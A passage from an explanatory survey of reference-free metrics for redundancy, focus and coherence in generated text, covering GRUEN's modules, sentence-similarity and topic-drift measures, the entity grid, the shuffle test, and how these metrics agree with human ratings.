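The module adds up penalties over all pairs of sentences, so text that loops gets a very large penalty. Ten copies of one sentence form 45 pairs, for a total penalty of 18. Zhu and Bhat say that the final GRUEN score lies between 0 and 1, so their program presumably cuts off values outside that range.

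One score reported by Zhu and Bhat doesn't fit the thresholds in either direction. They give −0.4 for two sentences that both begin "The brutal murder of Farkhunda, a young woman in Afghanistan". A penalty of 0.4 from one pair would require all four features to cross their thresholds, but the shared run is ten words and each sentence has 22, so the run is only 45% of either sentence. Reimplementing the module from the paper may therefore give scores that differ from those of the released program.

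On the 2,086 news summaries, the full GRUEN metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of non-redundancy, compared with 0.45 for SUM-QE. ROUGE is no substitute, since its correlation was far lower here and has been negative elsewhere. But the summaries averaged fewer than four sentences and came from older neural systems, whose worst outputs obviously repeated words. One of Zhu and Bhat's examples of bad writing includes "It's the bottle. A bottle in the water bottle." The features may do worse on current models if these models mostly repeat facts in new words.

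### Detecting repeated facts

Sentence embeddings can match sentences that have few words in common. A simple score finds the most similar other sentence for each of the n sentences in a text and averages the results:

redundancy = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The condition j ≠ i is needed because every sentence has a similarity of 1 with itself. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found that cosine similarity was typically above 0.9 between a text and its paraphrases and near zero between texts and summaries of other texts.

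That gap makes the task look easier than it is. Sentences in a good summary are related but don't paraphrase one another, so their similarities fall between those of unrelated sentences and those of paraphrases. "The bridge closed on Sunday" and "The bridge reopened on Sunday" would probably be very similar by this measure, yet a reader needs both facts. A threshold low enough to catch loose paraphrases will also penalise a focused text.

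Entailment is closer to the deletion test. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Engineers closed the bridge after they found cracks in two of its supports" entails "Two supports of the bridge had cracks", so the second sentence adds nothing after the first. The second doesn't entail the first, because a bridge with cracked supports could still be open. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. A metric can use a model trained to recognise entailment to count the statements that follow from the text before them.

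An entailment-based check first has to split sentences into separate claims. The faulty sentence in the bridge summary also mentions the ferry, which is new, so the sentence as a whole doesn't follow from the previous one. Comparing single sentences also misses claims that follow only from two earlier sentences together. Some entailed claims are useful, since a conclusion may follow from the facts before it and still be what the reader wanted to know.

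### Repetition in long reports

Long outputs give a system more chances to repeat itself. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, studied "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. They observed that these systems often rely on a few sources and repeat the same content across sections in slightly different words. They also report that an LLM judge that reads the whole report often misses this repetition, and may barely lower its score even when researchers insert repetition on purpose.

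Their method splits the report into paragraphs and gives the judge, GPT-4o, two at a time. The judge scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means no repeated viewpoints, examples or expressions, and the report's score is the average. The researchers leave out the first and last paragraphs, because some repetition is acceptable in an introduction or conclusion. They also use at most 30 pairs per report, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. Four commercial systems wrote 100 reports each:

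| System (2025 version) | Average length in tokens | Redundancy score (4 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports had the least repetition and the longest had the most, although four systems are too few to establish a trend.

The average also hides serious faults. A report with 40 paragraphs, not counting the first and last, has 780 pairs of paragraphs to compare. If one paragraph is an exact copy of another, that pair scores 0 instead of 4, but the average over all pairs falls by only 0.005. A random sample of 30 pairs would include the copied pair about 4% of the time. Reporting the lowest-scoring pairs alongside the average would help, provided the judge scores enough pairs to find the serious faults.

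To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports. The judge's redundancy scores differed from the experts' mean scores by 0.31 points on average. The researchers had adjusted the prompt to fit those same 120 reports, which weakens this evidence. If most reports score between 3 and 4, a judge that gave every report the same score could also come close. In a separate test, experts ranked three reports for each query, and the automatic ranking exactly matched theirs 61% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. But that ranking used quality scores as well as redundancy scores.

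*Nomad* (2026) uses a very similar prompt for pairs of paragraphs. It counts rephrased content and reused examples or data as repetition. The judge lists the repeated content along with the score, so a developer can check whether the repetition is real and whether it was needed.

The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) asked an LLM judge whether entries in a chatbot's memory were redundant and could be merged. Different wordings of the criterion led to merge rates of 100%, 6.7% and 40%. Two human coders agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People may agree more easily about sentences in a summary than about memory entries, but the result suggests that "redundant" needs a precise definition before anyone can call the judge's answers wrong.

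### Wordy texts that do not repeat themselves

A text can be too long without repeating anything. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a short answer. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, several models added its diameter and other facts to the answer "Jupiter". The researchers counted how many characters each answer had beyond a minimal answer they had written, then averaged the medians for three types of prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest excess at 23 characters, while GPT-5.2 had 87. Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier (r = 0.21), but the models varied widely.

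This measure needs a written answer for every prompt, so it isn't reference-free. It also doesn't separate repetition from unrequested detail. The verbosity scale in *SAGE* (2025), a system that tests chatbots with simulated users, has the same limitation by design. A response can get the top verbosity score whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a developer who used such a scale to measure redundancy would penalise thorough answers.

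Borisov and colleagues also describe ConCISE, a reference-free metric from 2025 that comes close to automating the deletion test. A language model shortens an answer in several ways, and an LLM judge checks that each version keeps the meaning and the named entities. If much of the answer can be removed without changing its meaning, the answer was probably redundant. The method needs several extra model calls per answer, and Borisov and colleagues warn that the result depends on the choice of model and prompts. It also wouldn't remove the diameter of Jupiter, which is part of the answer's meaning even though the user didn't ask for it.

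## Focus: whether every sentence belongs to the subject

The bakery sentence in the bridge summary is grammatical and repeats nothing, but it is a fault of focus because it has no connection with the other sentences. The DUC question is whether sentences contain only information related to the rest of the summary, so a rater or a program can answer it by comparing the text's own sentences with each other.

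### Focus, relevance and coherence

Relevance is how well a text fits the request or the source. If a user asks about the bridge and gets an answer entirely about the bakery, the answer is focused but irrelevant. A metric computed only from the output can't detect this mistake.

Unlike coherence, focus doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. Shuffling an article about a bridge may make it very hard to follow, but every sentence still belongs to the subject. Reordering the sentences would therefore not change an ideal focus score.

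A text that changes its subject gradually is harder to classify:

> Engineers closed the bridge in March. Drivers took the ferry instead. The ferry's café sells bread from the town's bakery. The bakery won a prize for its rye bread.

Each sentence in this passage is related to the one before it, but the end is unrelated to the beginning. The DUC wording doesn't specify how much of "the rest of the summary" a sentence must relate to. The passage is focused if one related neighbour is enough, but most readers would probably expect all the sentences to share a subject, and by that standard it isn't. Researchers call this fault topic drift, although some also use the term for a sudden change of subject.

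### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

The standard measure compares each sentence with the next. For a text of n sentences with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the average is:

adjacent similarity = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁)

Pitler and colleagues used word counts as the vectors and also recorded the lowest and highest similarity in each summary. The lowest value can reveal a single stray sentence that the average hides.

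Word counts can give odd results. The table shows the cosine between "Engineers closed the bridge in March" and three possible next sentences:

| Next sentence | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on Sunday | the, bridge | 2/√30 = 0.37 |
| The bakery won a prize | the | 1/√30 = 0.18 |
| Drivers took a ferry instead | none | 0 |

The ferry sentence follows naturally but scores lower than the bakery sentence, whose whole score comes from the word "the". Removing stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") would reduce the bakery sentence's score to 0 but would not raise the ferry sentence's score.

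Word Mover's Distance (WMD) can match related words that are spelled differently. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, start from word vectors, in which words that occur in similar contexts are close together. They remove stop words and give each text a total weight of 1, which its remaining words share in proportion to how often they occur. WMD is the least total distance that this weight must travel to turn one text into the other:

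WMD = min Σ Tᵢⱼ × c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the straight-line distance between the vectors of words i and j, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that moves from i to j. The amounts leaving each word in one text must add up to that word's weight, as must the amounts arriving at each word in the other text.

In their example, "The President greets the press in Chicago" has four words left after the stop words are gone, with a weight of 0.25 each. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" also has four, and each has a close counterpart: Obama and President, speaks and greets, media and press, Illinois and Chicago. Each pair contributes 0.25 times the distance between its vectors, and the four contributions add up to:

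0.45 + 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 1.07

For "The band gave a concert in Japan", the sum is larger:

0.49 + 0.42 + 0.44 + 0.28 = 1.63

A word count without stop words would find no overlap with the President sentence in either case.

Sentence length also affects the distance. "Obama speaks in Illinois" is 1.30 away from the President sentence. Its three words have a weight of 1/3 each, but each word in the other sentence can take only 1/4, so some of the weight must move to less similar words. Kusner and colleagues, who designed WMD for whole documents, note that short texts may exaggerate this effect, which is a drawback for a metric that compares single sentences.

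### GRUEN's focus score

The focus module of GRUEN turns WMD into a similarity and subtracts 0.1 for each weak link between neighbouring sentences:

y_f = −0.1 × (number of adjacent pairs with a similarity below 0.05)

The best possible score is 0. Zhu and Bhat give no formula for turning the distance into a similarity, so it is hard to tell how strict the threshold is. If the similarity were e^(−WMD), for instance, a pair would be penalized only at a distance of about 3.0 or more. The sentences about the President and the band would have a similarity of 0.20 and would not be penalized.

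Zhu and Bhat's example of poor focus is a three-sentence summary about children's cough medicines. It begins with a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee that "will meet Oct.", then explains why regulators approved such products decades ago without adequate testing, and ends with a fragment naming a professor who has studied the medicines. The summary scores −0.1. They describe both adjacent pairs of sentences as having low similarity, but two penalties would give −0.2, so only one pair can have fallen below the threshold. A six-sentence account of the FDA's review of the same medicines scores 0.

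The example is not a very clear case of poor focus, since all three sentences could come from one article on the safety of these medicines. The summary's main problem is that it doesn't explain how the committee and the professor relate to that subject.

Counting weak links is also a poor way to measure how much of a text is off the subject. A stray sentence at the end of a summary creates one weak link, but the same sentence in the middle creates two and doubles the penalty. A summary with five sentences about the bridge followed by five about the bakery has only one weak link, so it would get −0.1, the same as a summary with a single stray sentence at the end. The passage that drifts from the bridge to the rye bread would probably get no penalty.

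The rule could also wrongly penalise related sentences, such as "The mayor resigned on Friday. Investigators had found cash in his freezer." Only the stop word "his" refers back to the first sentence, and the remaining words may be far enough apart to trigger the penalty.

Any score based on neighbouring sentences can also change when the sentences are shuffled. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* reports a test on deliberately disordered texts, in which both the average and the lowest similarity between adjacent sentences fell as the disorder increased. This suited the study's aim of measuring coherence, but it would be a flaw in a focus metric, because shuffling sentences doesn't change whether they belong to the subject.

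### The conflict with redundancy

Two copies of a sentence have a cosine similarity of 1 and a WMD of 0, the best possible values. A metric that averages the similarity between adjacent sentences would therefore give its top score to a system that wrote one sentence ten times.

GRUEN avoids the worst of this problem because its focus module penalises low similarity without rewarding high similarity. Ten copies of a sentence get a focus penalty of 0, like any focused text, and the redundancy module penalises the repetition.

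Another option is to measure repetition separately and correct for it. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* did this for patients' speech, where repetition can raise similarity scores even when the speech is incoherent. Similarity scores alone did not predict well which group a speaker belonged to, but they helped once the model also included a measure of inappropriately repeated emotion words. A metric for generated text could similarly ignore sentence pairs that a redundancy check has flagged.

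### Comparing each sentence with the whole text

A metric can detect gradual drift if it also compares sentences that are far apart. The table shows how this might work for the drifting passage, with invented similarities between sentence embeddings:

| Sentence | Similarity to previous sentence | Similarity to first sentence | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers closed the bridge in March. | – | – | 0.25 |
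| Drivers took the ferry instead. | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The ferry's café sells bread from the town's bakery. | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| The bakery won a prize for its rye bread. | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The similarity between neighbouring sentences never falls below 0.45, while the similarity to the first sentence drops almost to zero. However, comparing each sentence with the first works only if the first introduces the subject. An article that opens with an anecdote could look unfocused from its second sentence on.

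Averaging over all the other sentences removes that assumption, and the result doesn't depend on their order. But in this passage the sentences about the bridge and the rye bread get the same score, because no subject has a majority. The method works better when nine sentences are about the bridge and one is about the bakery.

*Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that compares sentences with a cumulative centroid, the running average of the sentence vectors. Because the centroid moves with the text, this measure should show slow drift less clearly than comparing sentences with the opening.

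Longer texts can be compared section by section with a topic model. The usual one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each group as a topic. It then describes a section by the share of each topic in it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a study of creative writing by AI, averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of the M sections:

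global similarity = (2 / (M(M − 1))) × Σ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

The vector tᵢ holds the topic shares of section i. If one section is 90% about bridges and 10% about baking, and another has the opposite shares, their similarity is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. Two sections with identical shares have a similarity of 1.

The result depends on the number of topics. With a single topic, every text would score as perfectly focused, and with very many, bridges and ferries might count as different subjects. *The Reader is the Metric* chooses the number that makes the words within each topic fit together best, but these topics may not match what a reader would call the subject of a text. A three-sentence summary also has too few words to estimate topic shares reliably.

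### Topic drift in generated text

Recent papers on text generation measure drift in several ways. *HawkesLLM* (2026), which simulates how a news story develops as later texts build on earlier ones, separates two kinds:

global drift = 1 − cos(current text, seed text)

local drift = 1 − cos(current text, weighted average of the preceding texts it builds on)

A chain of articles can have low local drift at every step and still end up far from the original story. The same pair of scores would work for the paragraphs of a long report.

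*Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares the beginning of a generated text with its end using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either. Drift is apparently one minus this overlap. It was above 0.88 for every generation method tested, on texts of just over 100 tokens. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of staying on topic, but word overlap may be too strict a measure. If each half of a text has 35 distinct words and the halves share seven, the overlap is 7/63 and the drift is 0.89. Two halves of a focused paragraph could easily have so few words in common. Scores for human-written paragraphs of the same length would show how much of the measured drift is real.

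Word associations can also pull a text off its subject. *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025) gives the example of a standard model that completed a sentence about a bat flying out of a cave, then explained that Batman is a fictional superhero. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous to provoke this kind of mistake, so the example is weak evidence of how often it happens. The same association could also keep a similarity score from detecting the change of subject, because "bat" and "Batman" probably have fairly similar vectors.

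In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to three sentences in each of 500 human-written passages so that they went off topic. They call this topic drift, but the change is sudden. In one passage, praise for physical education became praise for chess strategy. As a control, the model paraphrased the same number of sentences without changing their meaning.

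The table shows how far each metric's result for the altered passages was from its usual value for human text. The unit is the standard deviation between random samples of human text:

| Metric | Off-topic sentences | Harmless paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| General sentence embeddings (MiniLM) | 4.9 | −0.3 |
| LLM judge | 16.9 | 0.3 |
| CHORD | 79.7 | 6.0 |

Perplexity hardly distinguished the off-topic sentences from paraphrases, probably because a sentence about chess is about as predictable, word by word, as one about physical education. The off-topic sentences clearly affected the LLM judge's scores. But its prompt covered consistency, flow and overall quality, so the scores don't show that the judge identified the fault as one of focus.

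CHORD, the metric that Liu and colleagues propose, compares a language model's internal states for generated passages with its states for human-written ones. It needs a corpus of human writing and scores a whole collection of texts, so it can't identify which passage went off topic. The figures for the other metrics also describe averages over many passages, and detection in a single passage could be much less reliable.

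### Agreement with human ratings

Few datasets can show whether a focus metric works. SummEval (2021), a collection of news summaries that researchers often use to test metrics, has ratings for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. A stray sentence might lower the coherence or relevance rating, but there is no separate rating for focus. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on open-ended text generation, includes staying on topic under coherence in its instructions to raters.

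Zhu and Bhat tested GRUEN on seven datasets, but none has separate ratings of focus, so it is unknown how well its focus module agrees with human judgments of focus. The DUC data do have focus ratings, although these correlate closely with the coherence ratings. A model that Pitler and colleagues trained on the focus ratings picked the better-focused of two summaries 65.4% of the time, but only 56.6% without the cosine similarity of adjacent sentences. The drop is evidence that this similarity carries some information about focus, at least for summaries made mostly of sentences copied from different articles.

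He and colleagues found weaker support in human-written texts. They compared 131 measures with expert ratings of 4,800 English texts, 1,002 Danish texts and 500 Chinese essays. Only six measures were consistently related to the ratings in all three languages. Adjacent-sentence similarity and similarity to the cumulative centroid were among them, but their correlations were below 0.3. The experts rated coherence, which their instructions defined as being easy to understand, well organised and free of details that don't support the main point. A focused but badly organised text would therefore get a low rating, so similarity might agree better with ratings of focus alone.

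## Coherence: whether the sentences are ordered and connected

A text that stays on one subject can still be hard to follow if its sentences come in the wrong order or don't connect. In the bridge summary, for example, the first sentence is misplaced.

Local coherence is how well each sentence follows from the ones just before it. Global structure is how the whole text is organized, including how it opens, what parts it has and what order they come in. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, treat local coherence as necessary for global coherence, but it isn't sufficient. A report on a bridge could start with recommendations, then give the cost of repairs, and explain what was wrong with the bridge only on the last page. Each paragraph might read smoothly, but the reader would still have to go back to the beginning to understand the report.

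Cohesion is a different property. It is the use of visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated nouns and connectives like "but" or "because". These links usually help, but a text can have them without being coherent:

> The bridge closed in March. March has 31 days. These days, however, few people bake their own bread.

A passage can repeat a word from each sentence in the next without developing a point. Readers can also connect sentences that have no linking word between them. When they read "The road was icy. Two cars slid into the ditch", they easily infer that the ice made the cars slide.

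Counting the links between sentences is a poor way to measure coherence. In the DUC 2006 data, Pitler and colleagues found that summaries with more connectives tended to have slightly lower ratings for structure and coherence (a Spearman correlation of −0.06). Most of the systems copied whole sentences from news articles, so their summaries often included a "but" without the statement it was meant to contrast with. Pitler and colleagues expected connectives to become a sign of coherence once systems planned and wrote their own sentences.

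### Referential clarity

Pronouns can fail in the same way. Suppose a news story says "Maria Lopez led the inspection. She found cracks in two supports", and a summariser copies only the second sentence:

> The bridge closed in March. She found cracks in two supports.

Both sentences are grammatical and about the bridge, but "she" has no antecedent, meaning no earlier phrase that it refers to. Referential clarity therefore lies between cohesion and coherence, because the summary contains a linking word but not the phrase it should link to. Putting sentences in the wrong order can cause the same fault. If a summary uses "she" in its first sentence and first mentions Maria Lopez in its third, swapping those two sentences may fix the problem.

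Names can also be unclear. If a summary includes "Lopez found cracks" without identifying Lopez as an engineer, readers won't know who Lopez is. While developing their features, Pitler and colleagues noticed that poorly introduced people disrupted a summary much more than short references to organisations or places. They therefore recorded which kinds of words came before and after each person's first mention, and how many first mentions had no description.

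One group of features counted how often a program found a pronoun's antecedent in the same sentence, in the previous sentence or in neither. A second group of features used the source articles. One of them checked whether the sentence before a pronoun in the summary was also the sentence before it in the article. If so, the summariser had probably copied the antecedent along with the pronoun.

The comparison with the source was far more useful than the antecedent counts. The best single group of features, which included both checks, picked the clearer of two summaries 69.7% of the time. Removing the source-based features lowered its accuracy to 63.9%, while removing the antecedent counts raised it slightly, to 70.1%. Pitler and colleagues had expected programs that identify antecedents to make more mistakes on machine-written summaries than on human writing, which may be why the counts didn't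 help.

The more useful check works only for sentences copied from the source. If a system writes its own sentences, no source sentence corresponds exactly to the one before the pronoun, so a metric has to resolve references from the summary itself.

### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata measure local coherence by tracking people and things through a text. Their method draws on centering theory, according to which coherent texts tend to keep mentioning the same entities from one sentence to the next and to put the important ones in prominent positions, such as the subject.

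The entity grid is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is the subject of the sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has any other role, and a dash if it is absent. When an entity occurs twice in one sentence, the grid keeps the higher role, with S above O and O above X. Here is the grid for a text of three sentences:

| Original order | engineers | bridge | cracks | workers |
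|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers inspected the bridge. | S | O | – | – |
| The bridge had cracks. | – | S | O | – |
| Workers filled the cracks. | – | – | O | S |

Swapping the last two sentences gives this grid:

| Shuffled order | engineers | bridge | cracks | workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers inspected the bridge. | S | O | – | – |
| Workers filled the cracks. | – | – | O | S |
| The bridge had cracks. | – | S | O | – |

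The next step is to read down each column and list the transitions, which are the pairs of roles in neighbouring sentences. In the original, the column for the bridge reads O, S, –, so it contains the transitions O S and S –. Four columns with two transitions each make eight in total:

| Transition | Share in original | Share in shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| O S | 1/8 | 0 |
| O O | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| O – | 0 | 1/8 |
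| S – | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| – S | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| – O | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| – – | 2/8 | 1/8 |

These shares are the features that represent the text. Four symbols allow 16 transitions between two consecutive sentences, and Barzilay and Lapata also used transitions across three sentences.

The method doesn't assume in advance which transitions are good. A learning program receives pairs of texts, one known to be more coherent than the other, and looks for a weight for each transition such that, in as many pairs as possible,

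w · Φ(better text) > w · Φ(worse text)

Φ is the list of shares, and w · Φ multiplies each share by its weight and adds up the results. For the two versions of the example, most terms cancel, and the original gets the higher score if

w(O S) + w(– –) > w(O –) + w(– S)

This would be true, for example, if the program had learned a high weight for the transition from object to subject in the next sentence and weights near zero for the other three transitions.

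A program can use coreference resolution to link different mentions of the same entity, such as "Microsoft Corp." and "the company", or it can simply match identical nouns. Barzilay and Lapata also tried grids that record only whether an entity is present, and grids that count transitions separately for entities mentioned at least twice, because they assumed these entities matter more.

The grid's features contain no words, so swapping two neighbouring sentences that have the same subject and the same object does not change the grid, even if one describes the closing of the bridge and the other its reopening. Any method that only tracks entities will fail to detect when an effect comes before its cause in such a pair.

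### The shuffle test

To get enough pairs for training, Barzilay and Lapata took human-written texts and shuffled their sentences at random, assuming that the original order was better. They used news articles about earthquakes and official reports on aviation accidents, which averaged 10 to 12 sentences. For each kind of text they trained the model on 100 originals with up to 20 shuffled versions each, then tested it on about 2,000 new pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a method prefers the original, so guessing gives 50%:

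| Method | Earthquakes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Full entity grid | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Simplest grid (identical nouns, presence only) | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| Average similarity of neighbouring sentences | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Content model | 88.0% | 75.8% |

The full grid used coreference information from the original text, which a metric for generated text wouldn't have. Coreference programs rely on word order and do little better than chance on shuffled text, so Barzilay and Lapata resolved the references in the original and copied the results to the shuffled versions. This mattered mostly for the earthquake articles, where a grid that linked only identical nouns but otherwise used the same features scored 83.0%. That grid scored 89.9% on the accident reports, because their writers tend to repeat "the pilot" where a journalist would vary the phrase.

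Average similarity between neighbouring sentences did surprisingly well for a measure that ignores direction and so gives a text the same score when its sentences are reversed. This weakness hardly affects the test results, because few random shuffles are exact reversals.

The content model is the only method in the table that represents global structure. It learns which topics a kind of text covers and which topic usually follows which. An earthquake story typically gives the location, the magnitude, the time, and any damage or casualties. The model matched the grid on earthquake stories, which follow the house style of one news agency, but did much worse on the accident reports, which nobody edits centrally. It also depends heavily on its training texts. When trained on earthquake stories, it ranked the original accident report higher in only 31.7% of pairs, well below chance. The grid's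 accuracy in the same experiment was 67.0%, still far below its usual level.

The shuffle test became a standard exercise, often with articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. On those articles, later versions of the entity grid scored 84 to 86%, and neural models from 2019 and 2021 scored 92 to 93%. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (Laban, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reported 97.8% with a much larger pretrained model.

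Telling original texts from shuffled ones doesn't show that a model can measure coherence, because a random shuffle does far more damage than most text generators do. In a shuffled text of n sentences, each pair of originally adjacent sentences has a 1/n chance of staying together in the same order. A ten-sentence article has nine such pairs, so on average fewer than one survives. A model can detect the shuffle from a few obvious breaks, such as a pronoun in the opening sentence, and may still be unable to grade a summary with one misplaced sentence.

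Laban and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should use the test only as a probe, on models they haven't trained to do it. They also propose a variant that shuffles blocks of consecutive sentences. Shuffling a nine-sentence text in blocks of three keeps at least six of its eight pairs of adjacent sentences together, so a model has to notice that the blocks are in the wrong order. This made the test significantly harder for models but not for people.

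Even a subtler shuffle differs from real machine output in other ways. Barzilay and Lapata acknowledge that their synthetic texts only partly reproduce the faults of automatic summaries, which often contain pronouns without antecedents and sentences on unrelated themes. Shuffling also keeps all the original sentences, so the two texts in a pair have the same words and length, whereas a metric in actual use has to compare texts that differ in both. The original order isn't always the only good one either. For example, a reader could take three short news items in any order.

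### Sentence-order prediction and GRUEN

Some language models are trained partly on a related task called sentence-order prediction. ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT released in 2019, learned to predict whether two consecutive text segments were in their original order or swapped. Training examples for this task can be made automatically from any ordinary document.

Zhu and Bhat use ALBERT for the coherence module that their paper describes. The module cuts a text of n sentences into two parts at each of the n − 1 possible places. At each cut it presents the two parts to ALBERT as written and then in swapped order. Let pᵢ be the probability that ALBERT assigns to "correct order" for the text as written at cut i, and qᵢ the same probability for the swapped version. The coherence score is minus the average logistic loss, which one can write as:

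y_c = (1 / (2(n − 1))) × Σ [ln pᵢ + ln(1 − qᵢ)]

The best score is 0, when ALBERT assigns a probability of 1 to the original order being correct and 0 to every swapped order. A one-sentence text can't be split between sentences, so the formula can't score it.

Zhu and Bhat illustrate poor coherence with a summary about a boy in a drain. The first sentence describes how firefighters freed "the boy, whose leg was trapped", and the second how the drain cover had probably come loose. Only the third introduces him, as a 12-year-old who had fallen down an eight-foot drain in Peterborough. Zhu and Bhat suggest moving the third sentence to the front.

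This example suits the method well because cutting after the second sentence and swapping the parts produces the order 3, 1, 2, which ALBERT should rate as more likely to be correct than the original order. If, to use invented numbers, it gave "correct order" a probability of 0.2 for the text as written and 0.9 for the swapped version, the average loss at this cut would be 1.96. For a well-ordered text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss would be 0.11.

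Other mistakes are harder to detect this way. Suppose the middle two sentences of a four-sentence text are reversed, giving the order 1-3-2-4. The three possible swaps produce 3-2-4-1, 2-4-1-3 and 4-1-3-2. None restores the right order, and all move the opening sentence away from the front. ALBERT may well rate the faulty text above every alternative and give it a good score.

In Zhu and Bhat's tests, the module didn't significantly improve GRUEN's agreement with human ratings. It is also missing from the released program. In *Deepfake Text Detection*, Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022) used GRUEN to check whether attempts to evade detectors of machine-written text had lowered the quality of the writing. They mention in a footnote that the code they obtained from Zhu and Bhat does not compute structure and coherence, and that Zhu and Bhat said the omission makes little difference to the scores.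 In *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, Steen and Markert (2022) found the same gap and confirmed with Zhu and Bhat that it was intentional. In the public description provided with the code, Zhu and Bhat still say that GRUEN aims to capture all four dimensions, and they don't mention the omission.

The program's score therefore covers only grammaticality, redundancy and focus. Only the focus module could react to a change in sentence order, and it penalises only adjacent sentences that are very dissimilar. When Steen and Markert tested GRUEN on 1,000 pairs of original and shuffled news summaries, it scored the original higher in 50.4% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. GRUEN scores from this code do not measure coherence, even if a paper reports them as evidence of it.

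### Agreement with human ratings

Steen and Markert compared nine types of coherence measure, some existing and some newly trained, on the SummEval data. The data contain 17 systems' summaries of 100 news articles, and three experts rated each summary for coherence from 1 to 5.

The entity graph connects sentences that mention the same entity, with weaker connections for sentences that are further apart, and gives a higher score to texts with more connections. The unified model and the graph-based neural model are both trained to rank an original text above shuffled versions of it. SUM-QE was trained on the DUC ratings. BARTScore is the probability that BART, a pretrained language model, assigns to the summary given the article. Steen and Markert also trained their own classifier, which takes a single summary and predicts whether its sentences are in the original order.

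The table gives each measure's accuracy on shuffled news summaries, followed by two values of Kendall's τ with the experts' ratings. The first compares the average scores of the 17 systems. For the second, Steen and Markert compared summaries written by the same system and averaged the results over all systems. For the three measures trained by shuffling, the figures are for versions trained on news summaries:

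| Measure | Shuffle test | τ between systems | τ within systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity graph | 43% | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Unified model | 80% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Graph-based neural model | 84% | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| SUM-QE | 71% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| GRUEN (released code) | 50% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore | 90% | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Classifier | 93% | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| One human expert | – | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Even the expert who agreed least with the other two, shown in the last row, was far better than every automatic measure at telling which of a system's summaries were more coherent. That ability matters to a developer who wants to generate several summaries and keep the best one.

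Among the automatic measures in this table, GRUEN and BARTScore have the highest correlation between systems, although GRUEN can't distinguish a shuffled summary from an intact one. Steen and Markert traced most of GRUEN's result to its CoLA classifier and redundancy penalty, neither of which depends on the order of the sentences. Together, these two parts had a correlation of 0.71 with the coherence ratings, almost the same as the full metric. The systems that wrote more coherent summaries apparently also wrote more grammatical and less repetitive ones. This could easily change with a different set of systems.

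Evidence from system averages can be weak. Steen and Markert tested an even less plausible measure, the number of capital letters in each summary, and got a correlation of 0.42 between systems. Only three of the 17 systems produced any capitals, so the count mainly reflected which system had written the summary. BARTScore has a similar problem. Like GRUEN, it ranked BART's summaries above nearly all others, even where the experts disagreed.

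The unified model and the graph-based neural model showed the opposite pattern from GRUEN. They did well on the shuffle test but agreed poorly with the experts within systems. Steen and Markert suspected that this was because both models had been trained only to compare versions of the same text. To check, they paired original summaries with shuffled versions of different summaries. The unified model then did very badly, especially when the original was long, while the graph-based model tended to score the longer text higher. The classifier did well regardless of length. Its training required scores comparable across texts, as a metric's scores must be.

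The entity measures failed for a simpler reason, which is that a grid without repeated entities contains almost no information about order. In 18% of the SummEval summaries, a program that matches nouns found no entity that appeared in more than one sentence. The figure was 29% for the human-written reference summaries in the same news collection, but only 1% for the older DUC 2003 data. On full *Wall Street Journal* articles, where entities recur often, the entity graph had passed the shuffle test 89% of the time.

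The entity grid had done better on the 2007 DUC data, where Pitler and colleagues found that its features identified the more coherent of two machine summaries 63.6% of the time. A group of features combining source comparisons, antecedent counts and the similarity of neighbouring sentences reached 70.4%. Those summaries consisted mostly of copied sentences, so the ratings probably depended a good deal on whether a sentence had kept its original neighbour.

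### Marking errors in longer texts

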